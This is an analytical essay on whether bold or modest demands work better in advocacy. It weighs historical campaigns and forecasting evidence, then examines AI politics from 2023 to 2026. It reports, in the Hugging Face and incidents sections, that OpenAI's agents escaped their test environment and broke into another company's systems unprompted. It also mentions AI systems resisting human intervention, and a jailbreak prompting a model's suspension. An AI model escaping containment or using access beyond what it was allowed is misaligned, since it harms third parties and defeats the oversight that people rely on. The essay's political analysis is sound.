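In 1990, three same-sex couples in Hawaii asked the American Civil Liberties Union and Lambda Legal, a gay-rights legal organisation, to help them sue for the right to marry, and both declined. *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis, 2018) recounts how a local lawyer took the case at half his usual rate and in 1993 won a ruling that the state would have to justify its ban.

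For years afterwards, the organisations that had stayed away seemed right. In 1996 Gallup found that only 27% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage, and Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. By 2000 thirty states had passed laws against recognising them. The Human Rights Campaign, one of the largest gay-rights groups, concluded that it could not win on marriage for the time being.

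Evan Wolfson, a lawyer at Lambda Legal, drew the opposite conclusion and founded Freedom to Marry to campaign only for same-sex marriage. A foundation offered him $10 million if other donors would match it, but he could not find donors who would. In 2004 voters in eleven states approved bans on same-sex marriage, with an average of about 70% of the vote. The next year the main gay-rights organisations agreed on a plan to win marriage in ten states, civil unions in ten, weaker legal recognition in another ten, and a shift in public opinion in the remaining twenty. They would ask Congress or the Supreme Court to settle the matter nationally only after that.

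Campaigners had this strategy before they won. One of Wolfson's colleagues described its main steps in The Advocate in 2011, four years before the Supreme Court ruled five to four that same-sex couples could marry anywhere in the country. By the time of the ruling, 37 states already allowed it. The plan resembled Hutt's two programmes because campaigners asked each state for what it might accept while openly stating their final goal.

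But the victory came sooner than the planners expected, and outsiders were responsible for much of the speed. In 2009 Edith Windsor, a widow who owed over $600,000 in tax because the federal government did not recognise her marriage, asked leading gay-rights groups for help. They told her it was the wrong time. She found a private lawyer and won in the Supreme Court in 2013, and within months every remaining state ban faced a lawsuit. Still, caution was sometimes justified. After San Francisco's mayor began issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples in 2004, public support for same-sex marriage fell, and the eleven state bans followed that November.

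Accounts differ on how much credit advocates deserve for this change. Wolfson (2017), in *Perry's Fit in the National Strategy*, credits the strategy with doubling public support for same-sex marriage, from 27% to 54%. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, note that opinion moved too fast to be explained only by younger generations replacing older ones. Many people must therefore have changed their minds, but not necessarily because of a campaign. Lee and Mutz also tested whether opinion shifted because more Americans knew someone gay or because religious belief declined. Tim Gill, the largest donor to the cause, thought the most important force by far was the growing number of people who came out to friends and family.

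The best direct evidence that the campaign changed opinion comes from a test in California. After a week of advertisements meant to create sympathy for gay couples, support for same-sex marriage rose by 11 points in the county that saw them and stayed flat in a comparison county. The test covered only two counties, and the gain may have faded. Soskis thinks it unlikely that the movement could have won so quickly without its donors, but he leaves open how much of the change in opinion their money caused. That seems right, since the campaign's effect on the law is easier to trace than its effect on attitudes.

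Public support can also fall. Support for same-sex marriage reached 71% in 2022 and 2023 but was 65% in May 2026 (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026, *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*). Among Republicans, it fell from a peak of 55% to 37%. Legislators in at least eleven states have introduced measures calling for a ban, though most made little progress.

Same-sex marriage is an imperfect precedent for AI campaigners. Legalizing it cost no industry its revenue, and American courts could grant the right to marry without a vote in Congress. Courts are unlikely to rule that the constitution requires a moratorium on AI training.

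### American climate law

In 2009 several large environmental groups supported a cap-and-trade bill that they had helped design so that it could pass. The bill would have limited total emissions and let companies buy and sell permits to emit. The groups had formed the United States Climate Action Partnership with major companies. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), they knew that Democrats from coal and oil states would vote against limits on carbon, and they expected the companies to bring in enough Republicans to make up for the lost votes. The House passed the bill by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favour. The Senate never voted on it.

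In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the coalition's strategy of bargaining with companies and members of Congress without building support among voters. She contrasted it with the campaign for President Obama's health care law, whose supporters organised across the country and won in 2010. Meanwhile, the Tea Party movement was making it dangerous for Republican legislators to compromise, and business leaders could no longer deliver Republican votes.

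Some of Skocpol's readers agreed with her about what went wrong but not about who was to blame. The reviewer in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* agreed that the radicalisation of the conservative movement was the underlying problem, but pointed out that most of Washington had failed to see it coming. If Republicans would have refused any climate bill, a better campaign among voters might not have saved this one. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben objected to the question itself, writing in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that designing a bill that can get through Congress is "at best half the battle", because a small price on carbon would no longer do enough.

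The environmental groups gave up parts of what they wanted in return for votes they didn't get, which shows that a judgment about what can pass is a forecast, and that experienced people can get it wrong. The episode gives no reason to think that a stricter bill would have passed. Nor can comparing two campaigns show that Skocpol was right, especially since climate policy divided Democrats by region more than health care did.

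Campaigners later asked for public spending instead of a price on carbon. In 2019 young activists and left-wing Democrats promoted the Green New Deal, a plan for very large public investment in clean energy and jobs. When Republicans forced a Senate vote on it, it received no votes in favour and 57 against, because most Democrats voted "present". Three years later Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, after the vice president broke a tie in the Senate. The act was much smaller than the Green New Deal, but it also relied on spending rather than a carbon price.

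The activists may deserve some credit for that shift and for making climate a priority among Democrats. But politicians who had watched cap-and-trade fail had their own reasons to prefer subsidies, and the act could not have passed if Democrats had lost either of two close Senate elections in Georgia in January 2021. Its passage was hard to predict even in the final weeks. In mid-July 2022, newspapers reported that Senator Manchin had refused to support the climate spending, and many people declared the bill dead, but he announced an agreement less than two weeks later.

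### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is the closest parallel to a campaign for a moratorium on AI training. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple, and most Americans supported it in polls. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York, and that autumn voters approved the freeze in most of the states where it was on the ballot.

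The Reagan administration said that a nuclear freeze would lock in Soviet advantages and that nobody could verify it, and the campaign never overcame this opposition. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, after opponents had weakened it with amendments, but later that month voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. The following year Walter Mondale, who had endorsed it, lost 49 states in the presidential election.

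But in 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated all their land-launched nuclear missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, gives protesters in America and Europe much of the credit for softening Reagan's policy and bringing him to negotiate. The timing offers some support for this, since it was in April 1982, as the campaign was growing, that Reagan began saying in public that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

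There are strong rival explanations for the treaty. Reagan himself disliked nuclear weapons and had proposed eliminating this class of missiles in November 1981, before the American campaign peaked. The Soviet Union accepted only after Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Some historians also think the new American missiles in Europe, which the protesters had opposed, gave Soviet leaders a reason to bargain. A fair reading is that the movement made arms control more attractive to American politicians, but that the treaty depended on a change of Soviet leader, which American campaigners did not bring about.

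The treaty also included inspections that many American officials had assumed the Soviet Union would never accept. Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, but in 1987 Gorbachev's negotiators accepted them at missile sites and at a missile factory. When the Soviets proved willing to go even further, the American side withdrew some of its own demands, partly because it did not want Soviet inspectors in American plants. This case is a reason to doubt that great powers will never let rivals inspect their data centres, although computations are harder to count than missiles.

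### Why famous successes mislead

Campaigners who make bold demands often cite the abolition of slavery, votes for women or same-sex marriage, all of which were once politically hopeless and eventually won. Such lists leave out the hopeless causes that failed, such as world federation. In 1949, 111 members of the House of Representatives, including future presidents John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution to make it a fundamental objective of American foreign policy. The movement behind it had tens of thousands of members and a serious argument that only a world government could control the atomic bomb. The Korean War began in 1950, support collapsed, and few people today have heard of the movement.

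Suppose 1,000 campaigns demand something that experts consider impossible, and 20 of them succeed. Historians who study those 20 may find that most had a stubborn founder, patient donors and a clear long-term goal, but most of the other 980 may have had them too. An advocate needs to know how often bold campaigns succeed and how often modest ones do. From books about victories, she can learn only how often successful campaigns were bold. Even that figure is skewed, because few people write books about modest successes such as a change to reimbursement rates.

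Even a real victory may owe little to the people who claim credit for it. Soskis warns that once a campaign has won, it is easy to work backwards and trace its success to a series of decisions. He thinks much of the apparent power of Freedom to Marry's plan "emerges in retrospect". Same-sex marriage was also an unusual case. Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* (2017) compared the change in opinion on it with typical rates of change in two long-running American surveys, in which most attitudes are fairly stable. An advocate who expects opinion on AI to move as far and as fast is expecting something exceptional, though people may change their minds more readily about a technology that is new to them.

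People who recommend passable measures can choose their cases just as selectively, for example by citing the Senate's defeat of the Green New Deal but not the failure of cap-and-trade. The 98 issues are therefore better evidence than any of these stories, even though none of the 98 was as large as a moratorium on AI.

### How well people forecast political change

A claim that a bill cannot pass is a forecast, so the record of political forecasters helps show how far to trust it. From the 1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15%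 of the time.

Tetlock's 15% figure can't be applied to a bill that experts have dismissed, because he often asked whether something would rise, fall or stay about the same, and even the less likely of those answers were fairly common. Only about 2% of the bills introduced in Congress become law under their own number, although some others pass as parts of larger packages. A congressional aide who predicts that every bill will fail will be right about 98% of the time without knowing anything about the bills.

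A better test is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probability p that a forecaster gave each event and what happened (o = 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't):

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A lower score is better. Suppose two of 100 bills pass. An aide who gave every bill no chance scores 0.0200, and one who gave every bill a 2% chance scores 0.0196, which is almost the same. A third aide, who gave a 30% chance to five bills, including the two that passed, and 0.5% to the rest, scores 0.0125. She is the most useful one to consult, even though three of her five picks failed. An advocate should therefore ask an adviser which unlikely bills she has picked out before, and how many of them passed.

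Later tournaments were more encouraging about short-range forecasts. An American intelligence research agency ran a competition on forecasting world politics between 2011 and 2015, and a team of thousands of volunteers led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won it. The top 2% of the volunteers, called superforecasters, remained much more accurate than the others from year to year. Most of the questions had answers within about a year, so the results support taking a skilled forecaster seriously about the current session of Congress, but give much less support for forecasts about the next decade. Tetlock has written that the experts' accuracy in his first study fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

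Some slower changes may be easier to foresee. Tetlock and his colleagues checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists had done better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Nobody has run a similar test on forecasts about laws.

No one appears to have published a scored set of forecasts about AI legislation from 2025 and 2026, either. Many predictions from those years cannot be scored. Winter and Bullock, for example, think a treaty against frontier AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, but they give no probability or date. Wiblin's guess about the Congress elected in November 2026 is easier to score because he gives the number of votes that would prove it wrong. But he makes an exception for another alarming shock, so if Congress overrode a veto,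 people could argue about whether the exception applied.

The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against barring state AI laws suggests that such forecasts can fail quickly. Two days earlier, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had agreed on a compromise that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for five years. The deal collapsed when Blackburn withdrew her support. One surprising vote doesn't show that forecasters are generally inaccurate. Advocacy groups could measure their own accuracy by writing down a probability for each AI bill at the start of a session and scoring those probabilities at the end, which would take perhaps an afternoon.

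### Too few cases for global AI limits

Some advocates of strict rules argue that nobody knows enough to call global limits on AI infeasible. Governments have rarely faced a technology that respected scientists say could kill everyone, so there is no long record to use in predicting their response. They also point out that people who admit they can't foresee how fast AI will improve are often sure of how politicians will react to it.

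The past cases are few and mixed. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. Neither ban required companies to give up a product they expected to be among the most profitable in history.

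Suppose a sceptic sets the successes aside as too different and finds five past attempts that do resemble a halt to AI training, all of which failed. Like a bill's repeated defeats, those five failures would settle little, since they would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. But they would not be evidence that the chance is substantial, so an advocate who says "we can't know" and then plans as if a treaty were likely has misused the argument.

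Besides past cases, a forecaster can consider what the American and Chinese governments say they want, how much their companies would lose, and whether inspectors could detect cheating. On those grounds, one forecaster might reasonably put the chance of a moratorium in the next few years at 1%, and another at 5%. But the record of political forecasting doesn't justify saying that a moratorium cannot happen, particularly more than a few years from now.

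## What moved AI politics between 2023 and 2026

AI politics changed so quickly after 2023 that some forecasts have already failed. In 2023, many people working on AI safety thought asking any government for a halt was hopeless. By the end of 2026, members of Congress and of the British Parliament were publicly asking for a pause or for a ban on superintelligence. But Congress had still not passed a binding law on frontier AI.

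### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

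The letter didn't bring about the pause it proposed. In May, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. By the end of the year, President Biden had issued his executive order on AI and Britain had held its AI safety summit. The letter may have helped by getting newspapers to cover the danger. But ChatGPT had come out less than four months before the letter, so officials would have had to think about AI anyway.

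Much of this progress did not last. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the next month's summit in Paris dropped safety from its title. An advocate would have been right to conclude that spring that governments had lost interest, but their interest returned the following year.

### Two readings of a veto

California came closest to a strong law in this first period. Its legislature approved SB 1047 by comfortable majorities in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down.

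In the essay MIRI published, Soares describes two readings of the veto. He had advised friends who were drafting the bill to be much more explicit about extinction and to give the rules real force. The first drafts had only a little force, and the legislature removed most of it. One drafter concluded that the bill was still slightly too controversial and might have become law if they had weakened it a little more. Soares concluded that the bill was too mild to make sense as a defence against extinction. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would set America behind China, and JD Vance, who said it would protect the biggest companies from competition. Soares thinks both men believed they were hearing a plan to manage an ordinary industry.

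Soares admits that the veto doesn't favour either reading, since he and his friend could each fit it to what they already believed. Cruz and Vance are also poor evidence about this bill, because neither had a say in California, where most legislators had voted for it and only the governor's signature was missing. Newsom's explanation fits neither reading well. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and said it could give the public a false sense of security. But Newsom governs the industry's home state and had reason to choose respectable grounds for a veto, so his explanation doesn't settle the question.

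Later events fit the drafter's reading better. In September 2025 Newsom, who had refused audits and shutdowns, signed a narrower law by the same sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener. It requires companies to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million, according to Hindustan Times.

But this doesn't prove that a weaker bill would have passed in 2024. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to report on frontier AI, and he could cite their report when he signed the second law. In the two-session example, a bold bill that loses can be worthwhile if its defeat raises the next bill's chances, and SB 1047's defeat may have helped the second law in this way. Soares's reading remains untested because nobody has put an openly extinction-focused bill before the California legislature.

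Other states then went further. New York passed a law in December 2025 with faster disclosure and larger fines. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law requiring outside audits from 2028, according to Mother Jones. Audits became law in one state less than two years after a governor vetoed them in another. This looks like Levin's ratchet, although each step happened in a different state and industry opponents of regulation had softened the first two laws. The Illinois legislature normally finishes its main session in May, so its members probably voted before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, in which case the attack cannot explain the law.

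### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the Trump administration, which opposed nearly all binding AI rules, suspended Claude Fable 5 days after Anthropic released it. Officials used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods from foreign rivals. They were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, but Anthropic considered this one unremarkable.

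That account comes from Liron Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, an interview from the same month. Shapira hosts a YouTube channel about the danger of AI and wants its development to stop. He thought the government had acted for bad reasons and called the affair a "clown show", but he was glad of the precedent because technology companies could no longer assume that no government would act against them.

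The suspension is good evidence that a president can take an American model away from its users within days and without a new law. It is much weaker evidence that a moratorium is feasible. The order only stopped people from using one company's model, and it didn't need the agreement of a legislature or foreign government. A moratorium would have to stop every large company from training new models.

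The Fable order may even have made legislation harder. Prakash Narayanan, one of the interviewers, worried that such unstructured orders look selective and vengeful and make people in the industry distrust the government. A company fighting a licensing bill could cite Fable as an example of how officials use discretion. But it could also decide that a published rule is better than an unpredictable order. By August the administration had an unpublished framework for testing advanced models. The administration called it voluntary, but critics considered it a licensing system in all but name.

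Advocacy explains little of this change. According to the Washington Free Beacon, Trump moved from a hands-off policy to limiting releases because of the new models' cybersecurity capabilities. Advocates had been asking for a pause for years, and they got something like one from people who mostly did not share their reasons.

### The employees' letter and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 thousands of AI company employees signed a letter asking the government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. This was a smaller request than the 2023 letter's, because it asked for the means to slow down and left open whether anyone should use them. It also addressed a real obstacle, since governments still lack a proven way to check that a rival has stopped.

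The same month, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, soon proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain a way to suspend them, and let senior federal officials intervene if a system was causing harm. The FRONTIER Act, also proposed by a Democrat and a Republican, would require outside experts to check that companies follow their safety procedures. When Mother Jones reported on both bills in August, neither had received a committee vote.

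Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, told the magazine that the prospects for a safety bill had improved over the summer, as policymakers learned what Anthropic's Mythos models could do to computer security. He still thought Congress was "not all that close" to passing one.

Opponents of a pause had begun to take it seriously enough to argue against it in detail. The Washington Free Beacon compared an AI treaty to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when that treaty took effect, and four more have acquired them since. The paper credited American military protection with deterring many of the others. It added that Chinese hackers had already attacked Taiwanese government websites with a program built on a freely available AI model, so a treaty would come too late to keep such tools from spreading. In 2023 opponents hardly needed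 to argue that a treaty wouldn't work, because they could say that no government would consider one.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and said that the people building AI believed it could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. He repeated this on prime-time television. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry in an essay to pace the development of frontier models so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with him.

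Politicians reacted within days. The Democratic leaders in both chambers called for urgent action. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing activist, spoke at the same Washington rally in support of laws to slow AI down. Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about safety, but he now said that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned that the United States would lose the race to China if it made hasty rules, and Trump called the danger a hoax.

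Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new department to oversee the industry. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that companies that violated the law could be broken up and their executives could face decades in prison. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027.

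The company leaders' statements may have mattered less than they seemed to. Hindustan Times observed in September that no laboratory had fully backed any major state or federal bill, apart from Anthropic's support for California's law. In an episode on slowing AI, Rodriguez (2026) gives one reason companies might sincerely want a slowdown and still not slow down. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and further behind once AI does more of the research. This reasoning supports a rule that binds all companies, but a company can endorse it while lobbying against each particular rule.

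Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest there was also a financial motive, because OpenAI and Anthropic were spending investors' money so fast that a slowdown might have suited them. This could explain why an executive would call for pacing, but it hardly explains why an employee would resign. Whatever the executives' motives, their statements made it harder for a senator to dismiss the danger as an outsider's fantasy.

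In Britain, The Jakarta Post reported, more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of Parliament, urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a law against developing superintelligence and to seek an international agreement. More than 110 lawmakers had already backed ControlAI's campaign by January, but they had agreed only that superintelligence threatens national security. If many of the same people signed both statements, which comparing the two lists of names would show, they had moved from accepting a warning to calling for a ban.

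### What the midterms decided

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 (AP, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Several winners quickly claimed that voters had told them to act on AI. Casar called the result an early sign of a bigger political upheaval over AI. Some evidence supports these claims. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, published in *Time*, Chow (2026) wrote that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned on unease about data centres and beat Republican incumbents. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed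 heavily on their choice.

But AP attributed the result to high prices, the war with Iran and concern about corruption. In a survey described by News India Times' *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio*, voters named the economy, health care and the war as their top issues. Wiblin, who wants Congress to act on AI, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. These findings are compatible, because a voter who tells a pollster that data centres mattered a great deal can still have voted Democratic because of grocery prices. Resenting a data centre for raising electricity bills also doesn't express a view on superintelligence.

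Campaign spending on AI is also weak evidence of what voters want. Public First, which favours stricter rules and is partly funded by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* appeared. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate isn't evidence that voters preferred its policies.

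One of the group's victories seems to have backfired. In June it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Supporters of AI safety mobilised in response. After protests from OpenAI's staff, the company's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a further planned donation of $25 million. The group also spent more than $2 million on advertising to support Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, but he later backed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

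The new Congress will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Legislators may also behave as if voters had given them a mandate on AI, even if voters were mainly angry about prices. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear opposing voters on AI more than they fear the industry's spending. If enough members believe voters care that much about AI, this could affect their votes whether or not it is true.

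### What did not move

Trump continued to reject binding rules. In September he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external auditing, and he kept encouraging the industry to police itself. After the election he promised to veto what the Democrats passed. Sanders still thinks Trump may be persuadable on AI safety, partly because Trump "changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

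If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, its supporters would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, the procedure that lets a Senate minority block a vote. A moderate bill could plausibly win that many, and the election made it easier. But the president could then veto the bill, and an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat, that would require 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the party's total, and as many as 31 Republican representatives, almost a fifth.

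Republican sponsorship has not been enough so far. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September the Senate blocked a bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required developers to build in an emergency shutdown. Supporters also disagreed about what to pass. Besides the bills already mentioned, senators were discussing one that would let the government ask a court to block a model's release and another that would make developers submit models for government testing.

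The Democrats' first plans after the election were milder than the Sanders and Casar bill. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, lists independent testing of advanced models, clearer liability for harm and protection from rising electricity costs. Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, named electricity costs as a priority. So even after a landslide, the measures likely to be taken up first were ones a cautious advocate might have proposed in 2024.

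A scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, which AI safety advocates had nothing to do with, may offer the quickest way past a veto. The scandal broke in November, and by early December Congress was considering tighter oversight of chip exports and location trackers on some chips. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that legislators might put these measures into the annual defence bill, which Trump could hardly refuse to sign. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass as high as 65%. Trackers would also help anyone who later had to verify an agreement to limit AI training, although most of their supporters want them for other reasons.

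### Opinion that was already there

American voters wanted slower and stricter AI development well before the events of 2026.

| When | What people were asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Whether they would rather slow AI development down or speed it up (YouGov for the AI Policy Institute) | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Spring 2025 | Whether government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 80% yes |
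| Early 2026 | Whether government has done too little or too much to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65% too little, 8% too much |
| Late 2026 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly (cited by Wiblin) | 67% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
| November 2026 | Whether AI will do society more harm or more good (NBC exit poll, reported by NDTV Profit) | About two thirds more harm |

The survey questions differ too much to measure a trend, but opinion clearly did not swing from approval to alarm in the summer of 2026, so something else must explain why politicians moved when they did. Existing opinion may still have affected how far they moved, because a senator who called for rules in September was agreeing with most of her voters.

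How much people cared about AI may have changed more than their views, but none of these questions measured it. In 2023 AI was a subject most voters had read about. By November 2026 some of them lived near a proposed data centre, and 43 cities had voted to restrict data centres. Someone who had told a pollster for three years that AI was moving too fast might have first voted on it when a developer wanted to build one nearby.

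### Incidents, insiders and new capabilities

Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. The timing fits, since the AI Kill Switch Act followed the attack and the burst of statements from party leaders followed the resignation. But this is Wiblin's judgement rather than a measurement, and other events may also have contributed. Amodei's essay appeared within days of Coxon's resignation, and both came about two months before an election in which many Democrats were already running against technology companies.

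Earlier warnings from insiders had much less effect, which suggests that Coxon's words alone don't explain the reaction. The heads of three leading laboratories warned of extinction in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, gave similar warnings and risked losing most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Congress passed no legislation in response to either warning, and party leaders did not rush to respond. By the time Coxon spoke, AI agents had broken into a real company without anyone telling them to, so he was explaining something legislators had already seen.

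New capabilities made both events possible. In 2023, no model was good enough at hacking for agents to carry out the attack. This supports the critic of Soares who thought that opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had improved, as does Bullock's account, which attributes the summer's change to the cyber risk from the Mythos models. But capabilities don't determine which policy people will want. The same demonstration of hacking skill could lead a government to ban a model, buy it for the armed forces or subsidise better security software, and officials in 2026 disagreed about which response to choose.

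The case that advocacy caused a change is strongest for the British statement. ControlAI had briefed lawmakers individually and published their names before either the attack or the resignation. The group had also been proposing a prohibition on superintelligence, an idea Members of Parliament don't normally come up with on their own. Still, the summer's events may have made lawmakers who had accepted a briefing willing to sign a demand.

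Advocates probably had the least influence on the Fable suspension and the chip bills. They clearly supplied the text of American state legislation, but companies and their lobbyists largely decided how strict it would be. The midterms depended mainly on issues other than AI.

### Whether advocates shaped how people understood the events

A legislator could have seen the Hugging Face attack as poor security at one company, a crime that existing law already covered, or a sign that AI developers may lose control of what they build. Only the last interpretation leads naturally to a kill switch or a ban. Advocates had been warning about loss of control for years, so they may have influenced how people interpreted the attack even though they had no part in it.

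Some signs suggest that they did. Lieu defended his bill by saying that AI systems can "go rogue" and resist human intervention, which is how people worried about loss of control had long described the problem. SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement in 2024, and the idea reappeared in two federal bills in 2026, as Kingdon would expect of a proposal that specialists had kept alive. But a politician who hears that a machine has run out of control may think of an off switch without anyone's help. Legislators also drew more than one lesson. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic sponsor of another bill, described the same problem as a "five-alarm security risk" and proposed standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents.

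If advocacy and incidents strengthen each other's effects, asking which of them caused a change can be misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong bill has a 1% chance of passing with neither a campaign nor a shock, 2% with only a campaign, 5% with only a shock and 20% with both. Starting from 20%, removing the shock would lower the chance by 18 percentage points, and removing the campaign would lower it by 15. Those drops add up to 33 points, more than the whole 19-point increase from 1% to 20%. So Wiblin could be right that the shock mattered most even if an advocate is also right that most of the increase depended on her work.

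In this example, a campaign would raise the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point in a quiet year and by 15 points after a shock, so it would look almost useless until a shock came. If the chance of a shock were 30%, the campaign would add 5.2 points on average (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 15), 4.5 of them from years with a shock. But if the bill's true chance of passing with both a campaign and a shock were only 6%, the campaign would add one point with or without a shock, and the events of 2026 would have led to almost the same politics without it.

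Researchers could test which case is closer to the truth by comparing how legislators described the Hugging Face attack in the two weeks after OpenAI acknowledged its agents' part in it. If members whom advocates had already briefed talked about loss of control, while similar members without a briefing talked about security or foreign hackers, that would suggest the briefings had changed how they understood the attack. The comparison would be imperfect because legislators who accept briefings probably already worry more about AI. It would be more convincing if the unbriefed group included members who had agreed to a briefing that was cancelled because of an unrelated scheduling change.

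Researchers could also look for advocates' influence in the texts of bills. A bill that copies definitions from a draft advocates wrote in 2024 owes something to their work. Another approach is to compare countries, since the same news reached London, where ControlAI had briefed well over a hundred lawmakers, and capitals where nobody had briefed lawmakers. If politicians in both places drew the same conclusions, the groundwork mattered less than advocates believe. No published study seems to have done any of this for the events of 2026.

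The next incident could provide better evidence if an advocacy group prepares for it. A small group cannot visit all 535 congressional offices at once, so it could draw lots to decide which to visit first. After the incident, people who don't know which offices were visited could read each member's statements and record how she described the cause. If 30% of unvisited members blamed a loss of control, a comparison of about 90 visited and 90 unvisited offices would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 50% among those visited. It would miss most smaller effects. Some offices would say nothing publicly, so the study would need to start with more than 180.
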